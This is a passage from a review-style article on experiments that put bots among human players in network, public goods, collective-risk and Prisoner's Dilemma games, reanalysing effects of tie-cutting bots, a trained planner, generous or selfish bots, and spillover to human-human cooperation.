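Shirado and colleagues' 2013 data show how unequal the two effects are. Let *m* be the share of a person's neighbours who cooperated in the last round. Averaged over their sessions, the chances of a change of behaviour in the next round were

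1/(1 + exp(4.94*m* − 2.06)) for a cooperator to start defecting, and

1/(1 + exp(2.15 − 2.50*m*)) for a defector to start cooperating.

A cooperator becomes more likely than not to give up once fewer than 41.7% of their neighbours cooperate. A defector becomes more likely than not to convert only when more than 86.0% do. Take a cooperator and a defector who each have five neighbours, three of them cooperating. The formulas give these chances:

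| What happens to their neighbours | Cooperator starts defecting | Defector starts cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (3 of 5 cooperate) | 29% | 34% |
| The cooperator gains two defectors (3 of 7), the defector gains two cooperators (5 of 7) | 49% | 41% |
| Each loses their two defecting neighbours (3 of 3) | 5% | 59% |

Linking makes the defector slightly more likely to reform and the cooperator much more likely to give up. Cutting improves both.

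Adding links looks even less favourable to cooperation in the model fitted to the 2020 sessions, which also takes the number of neighbours into account. Among people with the same number of cooperating neighbours, those with more neighbours overall cooperated less. One more cooperating neighbour therefore barely changes a defector's behaviour, while one more defecting neighbour clearly lowers a person's chance of cooperating. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, a 2026 article on the same kind of game, attributes the effect of having more neighbours to social loafing, in which people in larger groups feel that their own contribution matters less. Cost may matter too, since a cooperator with ten neighbours pays 50 cents a round.

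Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, point to a similar imbalance. They argue that where people can change their ties, defectors may start cooperating to attract new partners, whatever their current neighbours do. Selfishness remains contagious in such networks, probably because cooperators retaliate against it even when doing so leaves them worse off. If so, surrounding a defector with cooperators does little to make the defector cooperate, and the cooperators may still start defecting.

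It is unclear whether linking offers were worse for cooperation than having no bots. Cooperation fell by 38 points with linking offers and by 29 points without bots, but with eight sessions per condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison with random offers is more informative because both conditions had the same cooperative bots and gave people the same number of extra chances to change their connections. Cooperation ended at 68% with random offers and 32% with linking offers. Only the random offers included chances to cut ties.

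The result may also depend on people being able to form ties without the other person's consent. Outside the laboratory, both people usually have to agree to a new tie, and Shirado and colleagues note that this requirement would probably change their findings. In an earlier experiment with that requirement, cooperation rose with the rate at which ties could change and did not decline at the fastest rates. A linking bot would be less likely to harm cooperators who could refuse ties with defectors.

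### How much of the gain comes from targeting defectors

Besides applying their rule, the cutting bots gave groups more chances to change ties, up to about 22 a round instead of 6. By Shirado and Christakis's count, the bots raised the share of possible ties open to change from 5% to 16%. Given the earlier findings on rare and frequent changes, some of the gain should come from the extra chances alone.

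Relative to the no-bot groups, the change in cooperation over the game was 48 percentage points better with cutting offers and 30 points better with random ones. As a rough split, about three fifths of the benefit came with untargeted offers from cooperative bots, and the remaining 18 points came from targeting defectors.

These estimates are imprecise. The published *p*-values imply a 95% interval of roughly 22 to 74 points for the difference between cutting bots and no bots, and roughly 0 to 36 points for the difference between cutting bots and random offers. Even with eight sessions per condition, there is good evidence that cutting bots beat no bots, but the evidence that their targeting beat random offers is borderline. The paper reports *p* below 0.001 for both comparisons, from its model of individual choices. That model, as written, lets groups differ in their level of cooperation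 but not in how fast it changes, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The raw data and code are public in Shirado (2020), *Bot Cooperation Experiment Dataset*, so anyone can run the comparison on whole sessions.

Starting levels of cooperation also differed by chance. The cutting groups began lowest, at 60.4%, so they had the most room to rise. If their low start was partly bad luck, their cooperation would have risen somewhat even without the bots' intervention. A comparison of only the last round puts the cutting groups 11 points ahead of the random-offer groups, instead of 18.

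The cutting bots also thinned out the network in the early rounds, and a person with fewer neighbours tends to cooperate more. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (2014) reports that in fixed networks, cooperation decayed whenever the ratio of benefit to cost was no greater than the number of neighbours. That ratio was 2 in the 2020 game, and people started with four or five human neighbours, so by this rule the starting networks were too dense to support cooperation. Sparse ties cannot fully explain the higher cooperation, because people added ties again after the first few rounds. By the last round, the cutting groups had about as many ties as the groups without bots, but more than twice the cooperation.

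The early loss of ties reduces how much the group gains from each cooperator, which the cooperation rate does not measure. A cooperator with two neighbours pays 10 cents to give them 20 cents in total, so the group gains 10 cents. With six neighbours, the group gains 30 cents. A sparse group can therefore have a higher cooperation rate than a denser group and still produce less.

### A single bot with five ties

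Adding 16 bots to a group of 16 people was a large intervention, even though each bot had only one tie, because every person was connected to a bot. At the start of the game, the bots held 16 of the roughly 51 existing ties, or 31%. Their 11.8% share of possible connections understates their presence, because most of those connections did not yet exist.

Shirado and Christakis therefore ran eight more sessions with one bot among 16 people. It began with five ties out of about 44, or 11%, and most people had no direct contact with it. The bot always cooperated in the game itself, and it dealt with the people it was tied to as follows:

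1. If a person defected in the last round, the bot drops that person and connects to someone who cooperated, chosen at random.
2. If the person cooperated but has a neighbour who defected, the bot suggests that the person cut the tie to that neighbour. If several neighbours defected, it picks one at random.
3. If the person and all of the person's neighbours cooperated, the bot offers a tie to another cooperator.

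Early in the game, the bot mostly changed its own ties to find cooperators. It then shifted toward suggesting that players cut ties, and eventually more than half of its actions were suggestions to form ties. Cooperation developed significantly better than in the groups without bots (*p* < 0.001, from the same kind of model as before), and cooperators became more clustered.

So most of the bot's late suggestions in a successful experiment followed the rule that had ended at 32% cooperation in the first experiment. Shirado and Christakis attribute the success to the bot adapting its strategy to people's situation. A simpler explanation is that step 3 only links people who have both just cooperated, so neither gains a free-rider. Testing the linking rule from the first round, but with offers to cooperators only, would separate the two explanations, but the study had no such condition.

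As cooperators clustered, the bot drifted to the edge of the network, probably because of its rule. Step 1 only swaps one of the bot's ties for another, while step 3 keeps adding ties between people. Once cooperation is common, the people around the bot gain neighbours, and the bot's five ties become a shrinking share of the network's ties. By then the cooperators had ties to one another and needed the bot less. The researchers interpreted this as people coming to sustain cooperation by themselves, but they did not remove the bot in any session to see whether cooperation would last.

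This second experiment has weaker controls than the first. It had no single bot that made random offers or simply cooperated, and it reused the same eight no-bot sessions for comparison. People with no neighbours in a round also made no choice in that round. This could hardly matter with 16 bots, since everyone kept a bot as a neighbour. In the single-bot sessions, however, a defector who had lost every tie would not have been counted, which could raise the cooperation rate without anyone becoming more cooperative. The paper also describes its bots as using only local knowledge, but connecting people to cooperators elsewhere in the group requires knowing how people outside the bot's own neighbourhood have behaved.

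### Exclusion as a mechanism

Shirado and Christakis call cutting ties to defectors "decentralized ostracism". Each person decides separately whom to stop dealing with, without a group vote or a central enforcer.

In theory, cutting ties with defectors has an advantage over fines and other punishments that cost the punisher something. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) describes two well-known weaknesses of costly punishment. A few punishers can hardly change a population of free-riders, and cooperators who leave the punishing to others do better than those who carry it out. The paper's mathematical model shows that excluding free-riders from the shared benefits can overcome both problems, even when exclusion is costly and sometimes fails. Exclusion costs nothing in the network game, where a cooperator who cuts off a defector saves 5 cents a round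 and the defector loses 10.

Exclusion can raise cooperation by protecting people who already cooperate or by making defectors change. A simulation in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) supports the first explanation. Its software players learned by trial and error, and cooperators could defend themselves by cutting ties. But when none of the players started with a leaning towards cooperation, being able to change ties did not produce it. In the human groups, cooperation rose from 60% to 79%, so some people must have changed, and the payoffs gave them a reason to. As cooperators clustered in the cutting condition, they gradually came to earn more than defectors, which did not happen in any of the other 16-bot conditions.

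Evidence on how people respond to being cut off is mixed. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that in Rand and colleagues' 2011 experiment, people who had refused to give were twice as eager to cooperate after being excluded. But Shirado and colleagues found that some players defected from the beginning and kept defecting however many ties they lost. *Ostracism and sharing in an intergroup context* (2023) reports that psychologists have also found that exclusion makes people less generous, and it tests the effect with a virtual ball game designed to make some participants feel left out. The experimenters decide in advance who will be left out of the ball game, so excluded players have done nothing to deserve it and cannot earn a way back, whereas defectors in the network game can regain ties by cooperating.

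Another reading of the 2020 result gives exclusion a smaller role. Each of the 16 bots kept its tie throughout, so even a defector whom every human had dropped still had one neighbour, a bot that always cooperated. The bots also offered defectors the chance to cut their ties to other defectors, and people in the 2013 experiment, especially defectors, often took such chances. A defector could therefore end up with a few neighbours who all cooperated, and the formulas above give the highest chance of conversion in that situation. The sessions cannot show whether defectors reformed because they had lost partners or because their remaining partners were generous.

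### A trained planner that kept defectors connected

A later study suggests that cooperation can grow even when defectors don't earn less than cooperators. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used the same payoffs and groups of 16, but the game lasted 15 rounds and the groups had no bots. Instead, a program outside the network, called a planner, recommended ties to make or cut, and people could accept or refuse. The planner had access to every tie and everyone's last choice.

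The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained the planner by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn more reward. Because this takes far more games than people could play, they built simulated players whose chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours they had, how many of those cooperated, and a personal disposition. They used data from real groups to set the constants for these simulated players. The planner was a neural network designed to work on graphs, and each training run lasted up to 50 million simulated rounds. Thirty runs from different random starting points produced similar strategies, and they tested one of these strategies on people.

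| Source of recommendations | Groups | Cooperation, last round |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed network) | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random, for 30% of pairs each round | 13 | 57.0% |
| Fixed rule that clusters cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Among the 208 people with the trained planner, cooperation finished 35 percentage points higher than in fixed networks. Cooperation began at 69.5% on average across all four conditions, so most of that gap came from the planner preventing a decline. Here too, the comparison with fixed networks favours the planner, because random recommendations alone raised final cooperation by 14 points. Cooperation with the planner still finished 21 points higher than with random recommendations.

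The bot learned a way of handling defectors that had not appeared in the earlier experiments. It almost always recommended ties between cooperators, and it recommended cutting every tie between two defectors. It recommended both making and cutting ties between cooperators and defectors, with more introductions early in the game and more cuts later. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds, compared with 0.9 per round in the last four. The network developed a dense core made up almost entirely of cooperators, with defectors around the edge. The defectors had few neighbours, but nearly all of those neighbours cooperated.

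Under the planner, defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so higher earnings do not explain why people started cooperating. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform is a more likely reason.

The planner and the failed linking rule both introduced defectors to cooperators, and the 2013 formulas suggest how the planner could succeed where the linking rule failed. A cooperator in the core with 12 neighbours, 10 of whom cooperate, has only an 11% chance of starting to defect, because the other cooperators outweigh the two defectors. A defector with three neighbours who all cooperate has a 59% chance of starting to cooperate. The linking bots could add ties but not remove them, so they could not keep a defector's neighbourhood small or clear other defectors out of it.

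McKee and colleagues then checked whether the strategy needed a neural network. They wrote a simple planner whose recommendations depended only on the two people's most recent choices and the round number. For example, it recommended cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups with 224 people, it raised cooperation about as much as the trained planner did. They used two other planners to test whether dense ties alone were responsible. One matched the trained planner's density but ignored who had cooperated, and the other added as many ties as possible. Cooperation fell with both, and fell fastest in the densest networks.

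The rule that clusters cooperators is the closest another team has come to repeating the 2020 cutting result, but it did not reproduce the rise in cooperation. McKee and colleagues based the rule on Shirado and Christakis's work. It first separated defectors from cooperators and then linked cooperators to each other. Cooperation declined slowly and finished only 4 points above its level under random recommendations. However, the 2020 bots also offered to cut ties between defectors, and the 2020 groups had a cooperative bot connected to every player. McKee and colleagues' groups had neither. Either difference could have left defectors connected mostly to each other, and neither study varied the two separately.

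## Bots that cooperate or free-ride among people

A bot can also play the game without changing who is connected to whom, contributing every round or never. In Shirado and Christakis's 2020 study, cooperation declined even with bots that always cooperated or played tit-for-tat. Other experiments show that such bots can modestly change how much their direct neighbours give, but people sometimes respond to a lot of generosity by giving less.

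### What one bot does to the average

A bot's contributions can influence people only if people respond to what others give. Many people give more when others give more and less when others give less, which is called conditional cooperation. *The determinants of trust*, a survey in six OECD countries, put participants in groups of four and asked how much of 10 units they would contribute at each possible average contribution of the other three. The slope of a person's answers measures their conditional cooperation. It is 1 for someone who matches the others exactly and 0 for someone who ignores them.

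Suppose four people have 100 tokens each per round and each contributes 40. If a bot that gives everything replaces one of them, each remaining person sees the other three give 40, 40 and 100, so the average they see rises from 40 to 60. If the bot gives nothing, the average falls to 26.7. The full contributor has the larger effect here only because 40 is further from 100 than from 0.

People's responses then feed back, since each person's change also moves the average that the other two see. If people have slope *b*, would otherwise have kept giving 40, and the bot always gives *B*, their contributions eventually shift by

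*b* × (*B* − 40)/(3 − 2*b*).

| Slope | Full contributor: next round | Full contributor: eventually | Free-rider: next round | Free-rider: eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10 | +15 | −6.7 | −10 |
| 1 | +20 | +60 | −13.3 | −40 |

People who exactly match the average contribution of the others end up giving whatever the bot gives, because the bot is the only player that never adjusts. At a slope of 0.5, where people change their contributions by half as much as that average changes, one bot moves the people in a group of four a quarter of the way towards its contribution. In a group of 20 where each person responds to everyone else, it moves them only a twentieth of the way. A small share of bots can therefore have a large effect in a public goods game only if people match each other very closely.

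Researchers disagree about why people match each other's contributions. The usual explanation is that they want to be fair. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* attributes most of the pattern to confused players who want to earn money and are still learning how. Part of the evidence comes from games with computerised groupmates, in which most people showed confusion about the payoffs. Another team had concluded that confusion cannot explain cooperation, because nearly all of its participants seemed to understand the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reply in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the people in one of that team's studies got a different comprehension question wrong, even after passing a quiz on the incentives.

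How long a bot's influence would last depends on why people cooperate. Fair-minded people should keep responding to a generous bot, while people who are confused about the payoffs might copy it at first and stop once they notice that keeping their tokens earns more.

### How far the influence travels

Suri and Watts's experiment is the clearest test of bots that always contribute or always free-ride. People saw what each of their five neighbours had given. In 13 sessions, four programmed players gave all 10 points every round, and in 17 sessions they gave nothing. Another 23 sessions had only people. In all five types of network, people gave more when they had a full contributor as a neighbour and less when they had a free-rider.

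Suri and Watts found that for each point the programmed full contributors gave beyond what people in those positions normally gave, the 20 humans together gave between 0.80 and 1.38 extra points, depending on the network. Each programmed player had five neighbours, so each neighbour gave about a fifth of a point more.

An effect of a fifth of a point would arise if people exactly matched the average of their five neighbours and their changes did not influence one another. Weaker matching, with a slope of about 0.56, would produce the same effect if people's changes did influence one another. These sessions cannot distinguish between the two explanations because nearly everyone had a bot as a neighbour.

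The 20 sessions in which the full contributors sat in two adjacent pairs are the better test of whether their influence spread beyond direct neighbours. People two steps away from them gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in the all-human sessions. Suri and Watts found that the full contributors influenced their direct neighbours but found no sign of influence beyond them.

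The experiments could have missed an effect on people two steps from a bot, because each network had only four to six of these sessions and any such effect would probably be small. If a bot gets its neighbour to give 1 point more, the average among the next person's five neighbours rises by only 0.2.

The result conflicts with a well-known claim by Fowler and Christakis that generosity spreads up to three steps through a network. Their data came from an experiment that put people into new groups after every round. Suri and Watts argue that "distance" in those data partly reflects people's own persistent habits, not influence passing from one person to the next.

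Liu, Safin and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, simplified the question by arranging students in a chain, so that influence could take only one path. Each of the 125 students played two single-round public goods games, each with a different partner they believed was human. At the start of each chain, a programmed partner gave either 9 or 1 of its 10 tokens. The first student then played with a second student, who went on to another game.

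In their next game, students who had met the generous partner gave 4.84 tokens on average, and those who had met the selfish one gave 2.90. For the next students in the chain, the averages were 3.81 and 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain. Each extra token from the programmed partner was associated with 0.24 extra tokens from the first student and only 0.04 from the second.

The selfish partner also had more influence than the generous one. Students gave about 1.6 tokens less after playing with the selfish partner, while the increase of about half a token after the generous partner could have been chance. Yet the generous partner's 9 tokens were further than the selfish partner's 1 token from the students' starting average of about 4.4. Giving often declines in these games anyway, but this probably explains little of the difference, since the second students in the chains,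 whose first partner had behaved like an ordinary student, did not reliably reduce their giving.

The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* describes another experiment, in which people knew that some players were artificial but not which ones. The bots' direct neighbours cooperated slightly more, but there was no significant gain across the network. The bots in the 2020 study did not stop the decline, which is also compatible with Suri and Watts's findings. A generous neighbour could raise the amount people give in each round without preventing it from falling over time.

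### Three people and one bot

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) used a game very like the four-player example above. Groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds online. Each player received 100 tokens a round. The software multiplied the total contribution by 1.5 and divided it equally, so contributors got back 37.5% of each token they put in.

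The bot followed one of three strategies: it gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. The instructions described the fourth player as either human or AI, which made six conditions. If anyone dropped out, the game ended for the whole group. Of the 310 people who started, 246 completed the ten rounds, and the analysis used 236.

The bot's strategy made little difference. In every condition, people gave about 40 to 50 tokens at the start and about 30 to 40 by the end. They gave slightly more with the full contributor, but the curves for the three strategies largely overlapped. The paper ranks the free-rider's groups in the middle in one place and at the bottom in another, which suggests that the differences were small. Every group contained a bot, so the experiment cannot show whether such groups behave differently from groups of four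 people.

People saw only the group's total contribution and their own payoff, which may have hidden the bot's behaviour. Suppose a person gives 40 tokens and the total is 220. The other three players gave 180, but the person cannot tell whether one gave 100 and two gave 40 each, or all three gave 60. They therefore cannot admire or copy a generous player, or resent a free-rider. The total can still influence them, but a bot's extreme behaviour looks like a moderate change in the whole group.

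In two-person games, players can easily see what their partner does, and programmed strategies have clear effects. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports that people cooperated more with partners programmed to play tit-for-tat or always cooperate than with partners who chose at random, and less with partners who always defected. Suri and Watts's players also saw each neighbour's contribution separately, and they responded to a single programmed neighbour among five. Nobody has yet run Mutzner and colleagues' game with both kinds of display, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

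The strategy comparison also had little statistical power. The paper reports about 40 independent observations in each of its six conditions, but these are individual people, not groups. There were only about 80 groups, or about 13 per condition and 27 per strategy.

The paper's own estimates show how large a difference to expect. Its model predicts that a person gives 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others gave in the last round, and 0.28 more for each extra token they gave themselves. The first figure makes sense as a response to the others' average, since reading it as a response to their total would predict more giving than the participants showed. A full contributor and a free-rider differ by 100 tokens, which moves the others' average by 33.3. By these estimates, people should give 4.7 tokens more with the full contributor in the next round, and eventually

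100 × (0.14/3)/(1 − 0.28 − 0.14 × 2/3) ≈ 7.4 tokens more.

Individual contributions varied with a standard deviation of about 21 tokens. Even if all participants were independent, the true difference between two strategies would have to be about 9 tokens for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the correlation within groups were 0.3, the difference would have to be about 12 tokens. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size its model implies.

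Another problem with the reported tests of strategy is that they hold constant what the others gave in the previous round, and the bot influences people mainly through that amount. The estimate that people gave 1.1 tokens more with a free-rider than with a full contributor (95% interval −4.5 to 6.7) therefore leaves out most of the bot's likely effect. The overlapping averages are better evidence, and they make a large effect of strategy unlikely but do not rule out one of 5 or even 10 tokens.

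The evidence on the AI label is stronger because it comes from comparing one half of the sample with the other. Mutzner and colleagues expected people to give less when the fourth player was called an AI. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. They concluded that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens, or 5% of the endowment, a limit they chose after registering the study's plan.

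The model treats people in the same group as independent and holds earlier contributions constant here too, so the limit is less exact than it looks. By the estimates above, a label effect of 3.75 tokens in each round could build up to about 6 tokens. Still, the label is unlikely to have had an effect large enough to change how these groups cooperated. About 19% of participants doubted what they had been told about the group's composition, and excluding them did not make the label's effect significant. After the game, participants made a single choice in a two-person social dilemma with a member of their group, and neither the label nor the strategy systematically affected that choice.

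People never saw what the fourth player gave, so they could not connect the label to any behaviour. A person who sees that the "AI" has contributed nothing for five rounds might react differently from one who sees a human do the same. Mutzner and colleagues say their result applies only to settings with anonymous totals, and they suggest that the human majority in the group may also have mattered.

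### Generous bots invite free-riding

Suri and Watts found that people with two neighbours who contributed fully gave more than people with none, but less than people with one. If people simply matched their neighbours, those with two should have given the most. Suri and Watts suggest that people will not give unless others do, but that a lot of giving by others tempts them to free-ride. They recommend spreading cooperative bots out so that as many people as possible have one as a neighbour and few have several.

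The sets of sessions being compared were run weeks apart with the same panel of players. Suri and Watts checked whether the panel had become less generous over time and found that giving in all-human sessions had, if anything, risen slightly. This makes their explanation reasonable, though no later experiment has varied the number of generous neighbours within the same sessions.

Researchers in Toulouse found a related problem in a game modelled on online ratings. Each person played with four bots, so bots made up 80% of the group. The results show how people adapt when bots dominate a group, but provide little evidence about what a few bots can do.

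Five players searched a table of 225 cells, each hiding a value from 0 to 99. In each of 20 rounds, every player opened three cells and gave each a rating of zero to five stars. Everyone then saw which cells had received the largest share of the stars. A player's score was the sum of the values they had opened, and the highest scorers earned the most money. Players therefore helped their rivals by rating honestly, and a misleading rating did not directly lower the player's own score.

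Of the experiment's 185 participants, 70 played in all-human groups of five. The other 115 each played with four bots, but believed they were playing with the other participants in the room. Depending on the condition, the bots rated cells honestly, deceptively gave high ratings to poor cells, or gave every cell the same rating. The researchers based the honest and deceptive bots on how people had behaved in earlier games.

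Honest bots raised people's average score from 40% of the maximum in all-human groups to 56% in groups with four honest bots. With four deceptive bots, the average was 31%. But people rated deceptively more often as the number of honest bots rose. They could find good cells by following the bots' ratings while misleading the other players. With mostly deceptive bots, the shared ratings were poor, and people rated more honestly or neutrally. The researchers suggest that some people were marking good cells so that they could find them again.

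Reliable information from bots does not seem to always lead to deception. In one condition, the researchers had optimised helpful bots to earn high scores when playing together, and these bots gave stars only to cells worth more than 50. People playing with them scored 48% and were more likely to rate honestly than in any other condition. In the researchers' model, people's choices depend partly on how many different cells had stars, but the model fits six parameters to only twenty data points, so it is weak evidence for that explanation.

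Only ten people played with four honest bots and ten with four deceptive ones, so a single person changes the share of deceivers by 10 percentage points. The all-human sessions took place eight months later in a different laboratory. The scores follow fairly directly from the quality of the ratings, but the shift towards deception needs testing with more people.

People in these two experiments did not know that the generous players were bots, so they were exploiting generosity, not machines as such. People may exploit a cooperative machine more readily if they know what it is, a pattern called algorithm exploitation. March's review of experiments with computer players found that people tend to act more selfishly when such players are present and often manage to exploit them. According to *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, people generally cooperate less with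 an AI agent than with a human when they know which they are facing, though not in every country.

### Playing through agents and playing alongside them

A bot's contributions may matter more when a group has to reach a target. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) used a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account. Players keep what they have left if the account reaches 120 units; otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it.

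The target equals what the group collects if everyone gives 2 units a round, which leaves each player with 20 units for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player has only a 10% chance of keeping 40 units, or 4 units on average. All players gain from reaching the target, but each would prefer the others to contribute.

Some participants played for themselves. Others delegated to an agent, which made all their contributions according to a rule fixed before the game. They either picked one of five ready-made agents or set the rule themselves, including how much the agent would give if the others' last contributions were above or below a chosen level. In the mixed groups, three people played alongside three agents taken from groups that had reached the target in the condition where participants set the rules.

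| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six ready-made agents, chosen by people | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents with rules set by people | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Delegation is a different intervention from adding bots to a group. When all six players delegate, nobody can change their mind halfway, hold back to see what others do or retaliate against someone who gave too little. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest this commitment explains the higher success rate. People also tended to choose helpful agents. Of the 48 who set their own rules, only about 8% made an agent that never contributed, and the most common choices were to give 2 units every round or to give more when the others gave less.

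Even so, there are too few groups to establish that delegation helps. Across both kinds of delegation, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups in which people played directly (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.20). A larger experiment did not find that delegation made groups more successful. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, tested 115 groups of four with a target of 80 units and a 50% risk of loss.

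With three possible contributions per round, groups that delegated to agents gave more but reached the target about as often as the others. With five possible contributions, they reached it less often than people playing for themselves, who succeeded 91% of the time. The delegating groups' totals varied widely, so some overshot the target and others fell short. People could not correct their agents during the game.

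The mixed groups in the 2022 experiment are closer to those in the other studies of bots among people, although half the players were agents. They did about as well as all-human groups, even though the researchers had chosen agents with a record of success. The experiment gives no sign that putting successful agents into a group makes the people in it more successful. However, it compared 16 groups with 12, and the 95% margin on the difference is about 35 percentage points either way, so it could have missed a substantial benefit or harm.

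One possible reason is that people in mixed groups could still wait for others to contribute. In the mixed groups that reached the target, people gave the maximum of 4 units more often after the second round than people in successful all-human groups did, but they also more often gave nothing. Fernández Domingos and colleagues see the higher early contributions as a sign that agents can encourage people to act sooner. But the comparison includes only successful groups, and early giving makes success more likely whether or not the agents caused that giving.

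People in the mixed groups knew that some players were agents but not which ones, and many wrongly thought that humans had contributed more than the agents. In the five groups that failed, 80% of the people thought this, although the agents had given very slightly more. In the eleven successful groups, 48% thought so, although the agents had given about 8% more than the people.

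## Effects on how people treat one another

In the public goods experiments, people responded to a bot's contributions while it was still in their group. Contact with a bot can also change how people treat other people, an effect called spillover. Someone who has just played ten rounds with a selfish bot may be less generous to the next person they meet, even if that person has never dealt with the bot.

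To show spillover, an experiment has to measure how people treat each other. This is difficult in a network game such as the colour game, because people react to the bots and to one another at the same time. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing the bot and pairing people with someone new, or by leaving the bot in place and recording only the interactions between humans. Both designs need a comparison group that interacted with a different bot or with a person, since any first partner may affect how someone treats the next.

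### A new partner after the bot

Harrell and Traeger paired people with someone new in two preregistered experiments, reported in 2025 in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*. In total, 4,171 adults in the United States made 83,411 choices to cooperate or defect.

Each person played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner and then ten rounds with another. The first partner was always a program, but the researchers told some people it was a robot and others that it was a fellow participant. The program either always cooperated, always defected, played tit-for-tat or chose at random. The researchers told everyone, correctly, that the second partner was another participant. One randomly chosen round determined each person's bonus.

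The program followed the same four rules under both descriptions, so the design separates the effect of believing a partner is a bot from the effect of the partner's behaviour. The table gives each effect as an odds ratio for cooperating with the second partner, with 95% intervals in brackets. A ratio below 1 means less cooperation.

| What differed in the first game | First experiment | Second experiment |
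|---|---|---|
| Described as a bot, compared with a human | 0.48 (0.37 to 0.64) | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.89) |
| Tit-for-tat, compared with random choices | 3.11 (2.09 to 4.56) | 1.93 (1.51 to 2.38) |
| Always cooperated, compared with random choices | 1.86 (1.24 to 2.66) | 1.60 (1.26 to 1.98) |
| Always defected, compared with random choices (change per round) | 0.66 (0.55 to 0.80) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.96) |

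In both experiments, people who thought they had played with a bot cooperated less with the next human. The ratios imply that someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time would do so 32% of the time in the first experiment and 43% in the second. The average fall across all participants would be smaller, because some people nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect.

The first partner's behaviour also affected how people played the second game. People whose first partner had played tit-for-tat or had always cooperated were more cooperative from the start. People whose first partner had always defected began much like those whose partner had chosen at random, but their cooperation then fell faster. In the second experiment, it was reliably lower from round 4 onwards. The benefit of a cooperative first partner also faded in that experiment, by about round 5 after tit-for-tat and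 round 3 after constant cooperation.

The two effects were roughly independent, so their odds ratios can be multiplied. Early in the second game of the second experiment, the odds of cooperating were about 1.4 times as high (0.74 × 1.93) for people who had played with a tit-for-tat bot as for people who had played with a supposed human choosing at random. People who had played with the tit-for-tat bot still cooperated less than people who had played with a supposed human using tit-for-tat.

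The second experiment is the better test. In the first, both members of a new pair came from the same condition, so two people who had just played with defectors would meet and could confirm each other's low expectations. People who had played with a bot were also more likely to suspect that their new human partner was not real, which might explain why they cooperated less. Harrell and Traeger therefore paired people at random in the second experiment. The overall difference in suspicion disappeared, but cooperation still fell, by a smaller amount. The second experiment also assigned people to conditions individually, whereas the first assigned them in batches of about 50, with only about five batches per condition.

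The estimates adjust for how often each person cooperated in the first game. This probably makes the spillover look smaller than it was, because the first partner affected that behaviour too. If people carry a habit of defecting from one game to the next, the adjustment removes part of the effect. The adjustment also results in comparisons between different kinds of people. Someone who cooperated in seven rounds out of ten with a supposed bot is probably more generous to begin with than someone who did the same with a supposed human, since people tend to cooperate less with partners they think are machines.

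No participants played only the second game, however, so the experiments cannot show whether playing with a bot made people less cooperative than they would otherwise have been, or whether playing with a supposed human made them more so. The comparison still matters where a bot replaces a person, but it is less informative about bots that add encounters people would not have had without them. Most of the network experiments did not disclose their bots, and if people do not realise that a partner is a bot, only its behaviour should carry over to how they treat others.

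Harrell and Traeger think lower empathy explains part of the effect of the bot description. In the second experiment, they asked people how much compassion they felt for their first partner and how hard they were trying to see things from its point of view. People responded before playing, so the partner's moves could not have influenced their answers. Those expecting a bot scored lower, and people with lower scores later cooperated less with the human partner. Adjusting for empathy moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, shrinking the effect by roughly a third. But the researchers did not vary empathy themselves, so some other difference between people could explain its link with cooperation.

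People may also judge each other more harshly after working with an AI. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024), participants did a creative task with an AI or a supposed human, then rated what they believed was another person's work. Across two experiments with 1,261 participants, those who believed they had worked with an AI gave lower ratings, even when they thought the other person would never see the ratings. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partner was the same GPT-4 model in both conditions and puts the difference in ratings at about a quarter of a standard deviation. As in Harrell and Traeger's experiments, the cause was what people believed about their partner.

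Mutzner and colleagues found no clear effect of the AI label or the bot's strategy on cooperation in a later two-person game, but this is weak evidence against spillover. With 114 people in one label condition and 122 in the other, the 95% margin of error on the difference in cooperation is about 13 percentage points. The odds ratio of 0.74 corresponds to a difference of 7 or 8 points at most, and an effect that small could easily have gone undetected. The bot also had less chance to influence people, since they saw only group totals.

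### Talk between people when a robot is in the team

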